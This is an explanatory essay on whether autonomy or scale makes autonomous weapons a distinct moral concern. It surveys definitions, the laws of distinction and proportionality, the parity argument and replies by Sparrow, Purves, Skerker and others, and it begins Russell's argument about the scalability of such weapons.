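# Whether scale or autonomy makes autonomous weapons a distinct moral concern

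## What autonomous weapons are, and what "autonomy" and "scale" mean

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and philosophers have argued about them for longer. Much of the argument is about whether these weapons raise a moral problem that other weapons do not. If they do, it might come from the machine choosing the target, or from the number of weapons a few people can release when they don't have to choose the targets themselves.

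Suppose a soldier sees an enemy truck and fires a guided missile at it. Another soldier sets a drone to find and destroy a truck of that type, releases it over a stretch of road, and learns only afterwards which truck it hit. A third soldier releases ten thousand of the same drones.

The single drone may kill the same number of people as the missile and take the same number of people to launch, but it differs in how a particular truck becomes the target. With ten thousand drones, the soldier still chooses only a type of target and an area, never a particular vehicle, but one person can launch a much larger attack. Critics of autonomous weapons who object to the single drone therefore need quite different arguments from those who object only to the ten thousand.

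### Autonomy as a division of labour

"Autonomous" here describes which tasks a person does and which the machine does. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) sort weapons by a person's role in selecting and engaging specific targets. When a human is "in the loop", a person picks the target and the machine only helps the weapon reach it. For example, a German submarine crew in the Second World War picked a ship before launching a Wren torpedo, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller.

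A human "on the loop" watches while the machine selects targets and fires, and can halt it. The Aegis air and missile defence on American warships can work this way when missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. But the supervisor may be too late to prevent a first mistake and only able to stop the system from making more.

A human "out of the loop" can neither monitor the weapon nor stop it. Israel's Harpy flies a search pattern over a wide area until it detects a radar that meets its criteria, then dives into it. The person who launched it does not know which radar it will attack. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz found no other weapon in service that searches for targets this way. That count is out of date. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already developing and using weapons that select and attack targets.

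Very little of this depends on how sophisticated the machine is. The American HARM missile, like the Harpy, homes in on radars. It has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, and it is useless unless someone fires it at a particular radar. The Harpy covers up to 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search. Its sensor and software need be no more sophisticated than a guided missile's. The longer flight and wider area are enough to change the operator's choice from a particular radar to a type of radar within a general area. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the same point by comparing a toaster with a mine. Both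 are very simple automatic devices, and the important difference between them is the task.

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares an autonomous weapon to a chess program. People write the program, and a person presses the start button. Within a few moves the game reaches positions that nobody has seen before, and the program works out from the board which piece to move and which to take. This requires information that the person lacked at the start, but no will, intention or awareness. In the same way, the weapon's selection of a target depends on what its camera records after launch, which the operator could not have seen beforehand.

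The comparison is less useful for judging how predictable such a weapon is. A chess program only has to handle pieces defined in the rules, but a drone over a road may well encounter a vehicle its designers did not anticipate.

Russell writes that the chess program "makes the decisions". In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) reject this wording, arguing that machines execute processes and that so far only humans make choices in any sense that matters to ethics or law. Scharre and Horowitz also use "decision" only for humans, and define an autonomous weapon by what the human has *not* decided. They all agree about what the machine does, but the wording matters because the complaint that "a machine decides who dies" draws some of its force from the ordinary meaning of "decides", which implies that whoever decides has reasons and can answer for them.

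### Disputes over the definition

The opening definition follows the US Department of Defense's, which Lundgren and Wood call the "standard view" and think is too broad. It covers missile interceptors and landmines. Read literally, it also covers combat dogs, and perhaps a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda. The definitions they call "demanding" are too narrow. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to announce that it had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

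Lundgren and Wood mainly criticise a 2022 definition by Taddeo and Blanchard, which says that an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states and may be able to rewrite its own rules. They argue that no army could test such a weapon well enough to use it lawfully, so the definition settles the dispute in advance. They propose a base definition of an autonomous weapon as a machine-based weapon system that, if it functions properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. One then adds whatever the purpose calls for, such as the level of autonomy, whether the weapon attacks people or objects, and whether it operates in a swarm (many drones that coordinate towards a shared objective).

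The bare definition seems the right starting point for a moral inquiry, since a definition that included unpredictability or mass slaughter would answer the question in advance. But it also covers a warship's missile defence, so anyone who objects to autonomous target selection as such has to object to that system too or explain how it differs.

The word "select" is also ambiguous. When an operator tells a system to find enemy vehicles that fit certain parameters, and the system finds one, Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asks whether "selection" covers both steps or only the machine's. If it covers both, people take part in target selection even with a fully autonomous weapon, but a definition limited to the machine's step leaves out what people contributed. The narrow sense is the useful one for the moral question. In that sense, target selection means settling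 which particular person or object the weapon attacks, as distinct from deciding that an attack takes place. The soldier with the drone therefore decided on an attack but did not select the truck.

Diplomats have drawn the line in much the same place. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), had already stated that a weapon does not fall outside the definition just because a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations meeting. Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair gave an interpretation of the definition. A weapon falls inside it if the attackers have named only a class of targets and the system determines which members of the class to engage,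 but outside it if the attackers have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. On this interpretation, the definition covers the drone but not the soldier's missile. The text also defines these weapons by what they are capable of doing. The group considered wordings based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them.

### Three measures of scale

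"Scale" is at least as ambiguous as "autonomy". It can mean the number of weapons released, the number of people killed, or deaths per participant, which is the number killed divided by the number of people needed to carry out the killing. An attack can be large by one of these measures and small by another, as some invented figures show.

| Attack | Weapons released | People killed | People needed | Deaths per participant |
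| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artillery barrage | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| One large bomb | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Autonomous drones sent against people | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |
| Autonomous drones sent against unstaffed radars | 10,000 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The barrage and the drone attack on people use the same number of weapons and kill the same number of people, but deaths per participant are 250 times higher for the drones. The bomb kills just as many people with a single weapon. The attack on the radars uses as many weapons as any of the others and kills nobody. Someone who says that autonomous weapons are dangerous "at scale" could mean the number of weapons, the number of deaths, or the number of deaths per participant. A cap on the number of drones would not restrict the bomb.

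If two people launch drones that kill 1,000 people, the attack causes 500 deaths per participant. If another 198 people have to charge, load and transport the drones, the figure falls to 5, and it falls further if we include the factory workers who built them. A claim that two people could kill a thousand therefore depends on who counts as necessary to the attack. Counting weapons can also mislead. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, distinguishes autonomous munitions, which are destroyed when they hit a target, from autonomous platforms, such as a ship or aircraft that would fire many munitions at targets it selected itself. One platform might do the work of a hundred munitions but still count as one weapon.

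Autonomy most directly affects the number of deaths per participant. A remotely piloted drone needs a person to fly it. Russell points out that autonomous weapons, by definition, don't need a person to supervise each one, so their owners could send them all out at once.

### The rules of war, and two kinds of objection

Two rules of the law of war, distinction and proportionality, come up constantly in this debate. Distinction allows attackers to target combatants and military objects, but never civilians. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) treats an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

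The Harpy shows how the rules of distinction and proportionality differ. Horowitz notes that it will destroy its target whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school. A hostile military radar on a school roof is a military object, so attacking it can satisfy distinction but may well fail proportionality. Someone has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and the person who launched the weapon may have known about neither the radar nor the school.

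According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of war, suggests that the operator must complete the duty to verify the target before launch. Sari replies that this is impossible when the operator has named only a category of targets, because the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, which nobody has identified yet. A proportionality judgment presupposes a verified target, so it cannot be complete at launch either.

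Objections to autonomous weapons also differ in whether better results would weaken them. A consequentialist objection rests on results, so proof that these weapons kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do would weaken it. That proof would not weaken a deontological objection, which holds that an act is wrong in itself, whatever its results. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, seemed to be making a deontological objection in 2019 when he called machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant".

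Much of the ICRC's case is of this second sort. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. One reason is that the ICRC finds it hard to picture a realistic battle in which using them would not carry a significant risk of unlawful harm to civilians, or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Another is that armed groups and criminals may get hold of the weapons. For weapons that target objects, the ICRC would accept a limit rather than a ban. They could be used only against things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because a tank is much less likely than a requisitioned bus to have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

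The claim that an autonomous weapon will break the rule of distinction is usually a prediction about sensors and software. It is easily mistaken for an objection of principle because the rule itself is absolute, and no military gain excuses aiming at civilians. The American and British delegations at the CCW have predicted the opposite, that automated target identification will reduce the risk to civilians. The worry about a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible, is harder to classify because people raise it both as a wrong in itself and as a cause of careless killing.

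### What "a distinct concern" could mean

CNAS's presentation urged diplomats to separate issues that are unique to autonomous weapons from issues that autonomy makes worse and from those that any weapon raises. That is a good start, but it says nothing about numbers. Once scale comes in, the claim that autonomous weapons are a distinct moral concern has at least four readings:

- Autonomous target selection is wrong even in a single use. The soldier with one drone already does a wrong that the soldier with the missile does not, and ten thousand drones repeat it ten thousand times.
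- It is wrong only in combination with scale. One drone is acceptable and ten thousand are not, and the wrong would disappear if people selected all ten thousand targets themselves.
- It brings more of a familiar harm: more deaths or more mistakes, of a kind that artillery and bombing already cause. A concern of this sort can be enormous without being new.
- It is harmless in itself but causes a new harm. If, say, it let a handful of people carry out a massacre that used to need an army, the objection would be to the massacre and to that new power, with machine selection as the means.

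Accepting the first of these four readings means rejecting the second and the fourth, because if a single use is wrong in itself, autonomous selection cannot be harmless in small numbers. The third is compatible with each of the others. It is also the most open to evidence, since a good enough record on civilian deaths would largely answer it, though it would not affect the first.

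## The view that machine target selection makes no moral difference, and the replies

The boldest claim against autonomous weapons is that a soldier who releases a single drone does a wrong that a soldier who fires a single guided missile does not. People who make the parity argument deny this. They hold that an autonomous weapon raises no moral question that a human-launched strike does not already raise. In steps, the argument is:

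1. When an army uses an autonomous weapon, a person decides to attack, sets limits on what the weapon may hit, where and for how long, and accepts the risk that something will go wrong.
2. The weapon carries out those settings. It has no purposes of its own.
3. Guided missiles and artillery also kill people whom the firer never identified, and few of us think those attacks wrong for that reason.
4. The one difference that has to exist between the two kinds of attack is the way in which a particular person becomes the target, and that does not matter morally in itself.
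5. So an autonomous weapon raises no moral question that a human-launched strike does not already raise.

Many critics accept the similarities but dispute step 4. The artillery comparison supports that step, because if it were wrong to kill people without having picked them out, much ordinary shelling would be wrong too.

Someone can accept this conclusion and still think that autonomous weapons are unacceptable. If shelling a trench is wrong, releasing a drone over the trench may be wrong for the same reason. A drone that often hits the wrong people is worse than an accurate missile, but the problem is its inaccuracy, which a missile can also have.

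Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, describes how impersonal a human-launched attack can be. *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Bogosian's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows a request for fire through the system. An officer or an observer in the field reports an enemy position, perhaps relying on intelligence analysed by others. A fire direction centre checks the coordinates for danger to civilians and friendly troops, then passes the firing angle to the gun crews, who fire. No single person in this process works out whether the killing is moral. Soldiers memorise their rules of engagement, which Bogosian compares to an algorithm, and when innocent people die, the blame often goes to a commander who had the wrong procedures in place.

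This is good evidence that killing in war can be acceptable even when no single person deliberates about each death, but weaker evidence that no human needs to judge the target, since the observer looked at the enemy position before calling for fire.

Bogosian also points out that some complaints about autonomous weapons apply equally to remote control. If governments go to war more readily when they risk no soldiers, a remotely driven vehicle has the same effect as a driverless one. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, agrees, although he wants autonomous weapons banned. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, makes a similar point about the idea that killing is honourable only if the killer also risks death. That idea would condemn high-altitude bombers, snipers and most killing in modern war.

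### Agent or tool

The best-known argument for parity is a dilemma that the philosopher Michael Robillard presents in *Does Terminator Have Rights?* (2025). If an autonomous weapon is a genuine agent that makes its own decisions, then it is responsible for its choice of targets, as a soldier would be, and it has rights, or at least interests that we ought to consider. If it is not an agent, then responsibility falls on the people who designed, deployed and used it, as it does with any other harm that many people bring about together. Since these are the only two possibilities, Robillard concludes that there is never a responsibility gap, contrary to Sparrow's earlier claim that nobody could justly answer for the deaths such a weapon causes.

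Robillard doubts that any computer program will ever be an agent. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (Robillard 2017) instead describes the weapon as a social institution in physical form. On this view, a set of procedures is morally the same whether software or an office building full of workers carries it out. Robillard observes in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that if the weapon did turn out to be an agent, switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight our wars might be a serious wrong. The same post also allows that some accidents may be unforeseeable and nobody's fault, but such accidents happen with ordinary equipment too.

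The same post names Susanne Burri and Steve Kershnar as allies. Kershnar states his position in the title of his chapter, *Autonomous Weapons Pose No Moral Problem*. Burri (2017) argues more modestly, in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, that a targeting decision is not always morally flawed simply because an autonomous weapon made it. That could be true even if most such decisions were flawed for other reasons, such as poor sensors. Burri's claim is enough to defeat the view that machine selection is always wrong in itself, but parity requires the stronger claim that machine selection never adds a flaw.

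The dilemma treats agency as all or nothing, but a guard dog picks out whom to bite and nobody holds it morally responsible, and a machine might be like the dog. The dilemma also settles only who is to blame. Someone could agree that the officer who released the drone is fully responsible and still think that the officer has wronged the person it killed. Three replies to the parity argument are of this kind.

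To test them, consider an attack in which nothing goes wrong. An officer sets one drone to attack an armed soldier in enemy uniform and releases it over a road that enemy troops are using. The drone finds such a soldier, and the explosion kills him at once. He is a lawful combatant, neither wounded nor surrendering, and there are no civilians nearby. The officer could instead have killed him by seeing him and firing a guided missile, or by burying a mine that the soldier stepped on.

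An objection to autonomous target selection has to apply to the drone. If it also applies to the missile, it isn't an objection to autonomy. If it applies to the drone and the mine but not the missile, it may be sound, but the problem is much older than modern software.

### Respect for the person killed

Sparrow accepts that, within a defined area and against warships, tanks or aircraft, machines might tell lawful targets from unlawful ones more reliably than people do. He bases his objection instead on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 argument that we must treat people as persons in whatever we intentionally do to them, even in war. Killing an enemy soldier can meet this standard, but the attacker has to respond to the fact that the soldier is a combatant, which makes him a lawful target, and so treat him as someone who might have had a right not to be attacked. Sparrow argues that when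 a machine picks the target, nobody stands in that relation to the person who dies, and in a sense nobody decided that he should die.

This argument treats the drone as the killer, a difficulty Sparrow himself recognises. Unless the drone is a moral agent, we could equally call it the officer's tool for killing, and then the relation that matters is between the officer and the soldier. The officer doesn't know who the soldier is, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. A particular person may already be at the missile's coordinates, whereas there is not yet any fact about who will die when the drone is launched. But there is no such fact when an officer buries a mine either. If respect is possible with cruise missiles and mines, Sparrow sees no clear reason why it would be impossible with the drone. He adds that the comparison may instead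 make us think worse of mines.

Heller also answers the complaint that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to a data point, arguing that people under a bomber at 25,000 feet are just as nameless and faceless to the crew. According to Heller, most American drone killings have been "signature strikes" on groups of men whose behaviour fitted a pattern and whose names the attackers did not know. A soldier killed by a missile fired from a distance cannot tell whether a person or a machine selected him.

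Sparrow replies to those who call the drone a mere tool by pointing out that its promoters praise its capacity to make complex decisions without an operator. The more accurate that praise is, the harder it is to believe that the drone simply transmits the officer's intention to the victim. This is a fair point against the promoters, but it is weaker against someone who never made such claims. Sparrow also concedes that at least some of the weapons under development probably have no agency.

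Philosophers also disagree about what Nagel's principle requires. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, read him as concerned mainly with the person attacked. On their reading, an attack respects its victims if it responds to something they chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and disrespects them if it responds to their ethnicity or to their presence in a certain place. The drone, which looks for a uniform and a weapon, largely meets this standard, but the mine, which kills whoever treads on it, does not.

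Sparrow therefore relies on convention. What counts as treating a prisoner humanely, or as desecrating a corpse, depends partly on what people in a society take the act to mean. Yet mutilating an enemy's corpse is a real wrong, even though the dead man feels nothing. Sparrow thinks most people already see sending a robot to kill a human being as treating that person like vermin. If so, the officer who sends the drone expresses a contempt that the officer who fires the missile does not, even if the explosives are identical.

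This version condemns the drone but not the missile, and whether it condemns the mine depends on what people think of mines. Skerker and colleagues object that the weapons we usually call evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, and that autonomous weapons need not. The example of the corpse partly answers that objection, because it involves no suffering either. A harder problem for Sparrow is that an argument from shared understanding needs evidence that people share that understanding. He cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to robots being allowed to kill, but newer evidence is more mixed.

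Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 adults between January and March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. To measure principled opposition, they asked respondents to rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7: that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. National averages ranged from 5.08 in China to 5.82 in Italy, well above the midpoint of 4.

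The respondents also rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, including a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. This system was the least popular of the six in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. People with stronger principled opposition tended to rate the system lower, but the belief that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor of its ratings. These ratings may overstate acceptance a little, because people with strong principled objections were more likely to rate none of the six uses.

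Many people agree that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable and still find one of them more or less appropriate, so the convention is weak at best. The three statements are also a poor test of parity, since none mentions missiles or mines. Someone who insists on "human control" may well think that an officer who sets the area and the type of target is in control. To support Sparrow, researchers would have to ask people whether they see more contempt in the drone than in the missile when both kill the same lawful combatant.

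Heller thinks further argument cannot settle the disagreement. Someone who holds that death by machine is dehumanising, however many lives the machine might save, has made no factual claim that anyone could refute, so others can only accept or reject the premise.

### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a different argument in 2015. They said that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes get a moral question wrong. This does not apply to the drone in the test case, which gets nothing wrong. But they also argued that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons, because it would not act for reasons at all.

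Just war theorists since Augustine have asked why soldiers kill as well as whom they kill. On the usual accounts, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to treat some fact as counting in favour of an action. Machines seem to have neither. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare the machine to a sociopath who obeys the rules of war but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind them. Armies cannot keep every sociopath out, but we would think badly of a government that deliberately recruited them, even if they killed only lawful targets.

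In their later paper with Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledged that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones, such as hatred or pleasure in killing. The three write that if most soldiers acted from evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to welcome the machines.

Heller doubts that real soldiers come close to the ideal with which critics compare machines. In a firefight, few soldiers think about the value of the life they are about to take, and most just want to survive. Heller makes the same reply to those who say that killing is permissible only if it troubles the killer. Some soldiers who kill remotely feel very little, and the officer who activates an autonomous weapon can be as troubled by it as anyone. It would be odd if the missile strike in the test case became wrong because the officer who fired the missile was untroubled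 afterwards.

The simplest answer on behalf of parity is that a missile has no reasons either. The officer who fires the missile and the officer who releases the drone have the same reasons, that the soldier is an enemy combatant and that killing him helps to win the road. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could reply that a missile doesn't pick anyone out, so the officer's reasons cover everything that calls for a reason. They could add that the drone does pick someone out, and that nobody's reasons answer the question of why it picked *this* soldier.

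People often can't answer that question either, though. A rifleman who faces two enemy soldiers and shoots the one on the left needs a reason to shoot an enemy soldier, and he has one, but he doesn't need a further reason for choosing him over the other.

The mine is a harder case for this argument than the missile. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that there would be a serious objection to a mine with a camera that explodes under soldiers but not under children. The objection does not apply to an ordinary mine, because only the mine with the camera chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. But they think other considerations can outweigh the objection, so the mine with the camera may still be the better weapon. They say the same about autonomous weapons in general. In a passage that Heller quotes, they allow that a fall in civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000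 might well override the objection.

Their view is consistent, but it implies that a mine becomes worse in one important respect when an engineer modifies it to spare children, which is hard to believe.

### The soldiers' contract

Skerker and colleagues think that the arguments from respect and from right reasons both draw on something deeper, the relation between enemy soldiers. They start from a question about ordinary war. Why does a soldier who kills an enemy soldier in battle not wrong him? Their answer, and what they infer from it, is roughly this:

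1. Each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who obey the rules of war, and in return gains permission to attack them.
2. A person can give up such a right only to someone who can bear duties, which requires an understanding of moral reasons and of the value of a human life.
3. A machine cannot fear death, savour life or care about projects of its own, so it cannot understand what a life is worth and cannot bear duties.
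4. An officer who has permission to attack cannot pass it on to something that could never have received it directly.
5. So an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers wrongs them, however lawful they are as targets.

No soldier signs this contract, but the claim is that we can model volunteers as accepting it because it lets soldiers on both sides defend their countries without wronging one another and spares everyone some needless suffering. Two examples from civilian life support step 4. A client who lets an accountant see her financial papers has not allowed the accountant to send them to another firm. An executive cannot hand over a business negotiation to a seven-year-old daughter.

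The missile passes this test. A soldier who fires a gun targets the enemy himself, whatever the distance, and a missile officer on a submarine still makes the targeting decision and can grapple with its weight. The contract therefore accounts for how the drone could wrong a lawful combatant whom the missile would not have wronged, which is hard to do with the other two replies. It also avoids the problem of soldiers' motives, because it concerns whether the attacker is capable of acting on moral reasons, and a soldier who kills in anger still has that capacity.

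It is hard to say which weapons the argument applies to. Skerker and colleagues consider a dilemma much like Robillard's. A simple weapon is not an agent, so the officer who uses it does the killing and has delegated nothing. A weapon sophisticated enough to obey the morality of war would have to be a moral agent, and then soldiers could give up their rights against it after all. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons.

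This is a large concession, since it exempts the mine. It presumably also exempts the Harpy, which needs no more sophisticated a sensor than a guided missile does, and any drone that only compares camera images with stored pictures of enemy soldiers. The drone in the test case could work this way.

That leaves future machines that don't understand the rules of war but can follow them at least as well as people do. To show that such machines are possible, Skerker and colleagues point out that soldiers may mistake a camera for a gun, react too slowly, miss, or know all the facts and still weigh them badly. A machine that saw better and reacted faster could break the rules less often than people do, even if it had no moral understanding.

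This shows that a machine can be reliable without being a moral agent. The officer who releases it may still be the attacker, since better perception and faster reactions are what one would want in a tool.

Another of their examples supports their view better. They say an army that attacked with trained dogs would wrong the soldiers it attacked, because a dog cannot bear duties. We would naturally say that the dog, rather than its handler, chose whom to bite, so there does seem to be something between a tool and a responsible agent. But it is less clear that the dog does its victim a special wrong. If it attacks only enemy soldiers and is no crueller than a bullet, many people would object to it no more than to the bullet.

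One can also question the terms of the contract. Nobody signed it, so its terms depend on what soldiers would have reason to accept. They might accept that enemy officers may use any weapon that complies with the rules and causes no needless suffering, especially if autonomous weapons turned out to be better than frightened young soldiers at recognising surrender. The soldiers would then have given the officer permission to target them, and the weapon would need no permission of its own. Skerker and colleagues reject this, saying that the officer doesn't count as targeting the people whom the machine targets, because the machine has an "intermediate status" between tool and agent. Their argument therefore requires that some machines have that status.

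They want to explain why so many people recoil from the idea of a robot killing a human being, but they do not conclude that using autonomous weapons is always wrong. One of the three admits to finding death by robot no more disturbing than death by terrorist.

### A description or a particular person

The officer with the missile chose a particular soldier, while the officer with the drone chose a description, an area and a length of time. This difference doesn't depend on any theory of agency, and in 2018 the ICRC based an ethical objection on it. In the passage Heller quotes, the ICRC argues that people who activate an autonomous weapon do not know exactly which target it will attack, where or when, and so do not apply their intent to each specific attack.

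Heller replies that soldiers have fought this way for a long time. The Mark 46 torpedo has been in service since the early 1960s. A helicopter crew can fire it in response to a sonar contact, and it then seeks out any submarine within range. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine listened for Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo at any that came close enough. Artillery crews use barrage fire to fill an area rather than hit a specific target. In reconnaissance by fire, soldiers shoot at a suspected position to see whether anyone moves or shoots back.

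| Attack | What the attacker chooses | What settles who is hit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guided missile at a soldier in view | A particular person | The attacker's choice |
| Cruise missile at coordinates | A place | Who is there on impact |
| Barrage fire | An area | Who is there, and luck |
| Mine | A place | Who treads on it |
| Autonomous drone | A description, an area and a period | Who is found to fit the description |

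Some of these examples support the parity argument better than others. The torpedo and the CAPTOR mine find their own targets, so on the usual definition they are autonomous weapons. Navies have used such weapons for decades without much protest, which is some evidence that people find them acceptable, but not that an autonomous weapon is morally equivalent to a human-launched strike. Both also attack submarines, whereas the closest old equivalent aimed at people is the anti-personnel mine. Most states have banned it by treaty, largely because mines go on maiming civilians long after a war ends.

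Barrage fire is a better comparison, because no machine selects the targets. The gunners kill soldiers they have never seen and only presume are there. Anyone who holds that an attacker must choose each victim individually has to condemn the barrage along with the drone. The drone may even be an improvement, since a shell hits everyone within reach and the drone is supposed to spare people who don't fit its target description.

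A person who watches an enemy soldier through a rifle sight may decide not to shoot, even though shooting would be lawful, perhaps because the soldier is eating breakfast and his death would not decide the battle. Sparing a lawful target does not correct a mistake, so a drone that selects its own targets takes away this chance of mercy even when it makes no errors. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wanted a human being to "decide afresh" every time force was used.

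Heller gives little weight to compassion in combat and thinks stress and anger do far more harm than compassion does good. A gunner who fires a barrage also has no chance to show mercy. In this respect, an autonomous drone is worse than a rifle or a remotely piloted aircraft, but no worse than a howitzer.

The difference matters more once we allow for errors. An officer who fires at a soldier in view can check that the soldier is armed and has not raised his hands, but an officer who relies on a description has to trust the drone to apply it correctly to everyone who comes along the road for the next few hours. That is a good reason to keep the area small and the time short. It is also a familiar one, since gunners who fire at a map reference have to worry about who may have walked into the area.

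### One weapon and many

If any of these replies succeeds, autonomy matters morally even when a weapon is used only once. They all seem to fail for a simple drone in the test case. Sparrow's argument from convention comes closest to succeeding, but it requires firmer public agreement than the surveys have found. The soldiers' contract could still apply to more sophisticated machines, if any turn out to be more than tools but less than moral agents.

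If all the replies fail, any distinct concern about autonomous weapons must come from something other than the act of selection. The parity argument doesn't exclude that, because it compares a single attack by a machine with a single attack by a person. A commenter on Bogosian's post remarks that it already costs only a quarter to kill a person with a bullet. The reply is that the main cost is labour. Choosing particular people takes somebody's attention every time, but writing a description of targets takes the same effort whether it fits one soldier or ten thousand.

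## The argument that autonomy combined with scale creates a new problem

The scale argument starts from the labour that machine selection saves, and it can grant nearly everything the parity argument holds about a single strike:

1. If no person has to supervise each weapon, a few people can use all the weapons they have at once.
2. Deaths per participant then have no practical ceiling.
3. Mass killing used to need many participants, and that need held it back, because some of them might refuse, desert or warn somebody.
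4. Removing that restraint is a new danger, even if no single strike is worse than a missile strike.
5. So autonomous target selection becomes a new problem when it lets very few people use very many weapons.

Introductions to autonomous weapons don't usually start with the scale argument. *Warfare* (2026), an overview of lethal autonomous weapons, opens with gaps in accountability, the fit with just war theory, and moral qualms about machines taking lives, all of which could arise with one drone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes closer when it warns that autonomy, swarms and pressure for speed could together lead to catastrophe. But the worry about speed is mostly about accidents, such as two sides' machines escalating a conflict before anyone can step in, while the scale argument would apply even to weapons that never malfunction.

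### Russell's change of emphasis

Stuart Russell, the argument's best-known advocate, came to it through a different concern. In February 2013 Human Rights Watch asked him to support a campaign against "killer robots". Its letter warned that robots might attack a child playing with a toy gun, and that they would lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians. In Issues in Science and Technology, Russell writes that he has come to see the focus on accidental targeting as a strategic mistake.

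Both sides were arguing about how often the weapon would hit the wrong person. The American and British prediction that automated targeting will spare civilians assumes that armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use remotely piloted drones. If different people use them, more often, against different targets and for different purposes, civilian deaths could rise a great deal even as accuracy improves. Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, compares this assumption to supposing that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they would once have thrown spears. He adds that nobody can consistently claim both that the well-trained soldiers of civilised nations break the rules so often that robots would do better, and that dictators and terrorists will keep their robots within the rules.

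Better target recognition would partly address the worry that a weapon will mistake a child with a toy gun for a combatant. But for Russell it may make things worse, because a weapon that can tell soldiers from civilians can also pick out the civilians. He mentions a swarm programmed to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of a religious group.

Russell also chose this argument partly for tactical reasons. He did not expect appeals to morality and honour to move governments that distrust one another's morality and honour, so when he addressed the CCW in 2015 he appealed to national self-interest. His precedent was biological weapons. In 1966 a group of American scientists warned President Johnson that these weapons would become cheap and widespread, and in 1969 President Nixon gave them up because he was convinced that they would make the United States less safe. Russell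 reports that his talk made him very popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and British. Choosing the argument partly for its persuasiveness does not make it weaker, but it is a reason to check each premise.

### Labour, cost and deaths per participant

Russell calls a system scalable if one can increase its impact just by having more of it. Kalashnikovs aren't scalable in this sense, because a million of them can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need something close to a whole state behind them. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them. Jones (2021) makes the same point about purchasing in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against these weapons. An army that buys twice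 as many guns can't do twice as much harm until it has also recruited twice as many soldiers to fire them.

"A few people" leaves out whoever has to charge, load and transport the weapons, and once we count them, step 2 turns out to be too strong. Suppose that N drones go out at once and that each has a probability p of killing one person. One worker can get k drones ready, and launching them takes c people however many drones there are. Then:

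deaths per participant = pN / (c + N/k)

As N grows, this figure approaches but never exceeds pk. In an invented example, half the drones succeed, one worker can prepare 1,000 of them, and two people launch the attack. An attack with 200,000 drones then kills 100,000 people and needs 202 participants, or about 495 deaths per participant. Adding more drones can't raise the figure above 500. If every drone also needs its own pilot, the same attack takes more than 200,000 people, and the figure falls to about 0.5.

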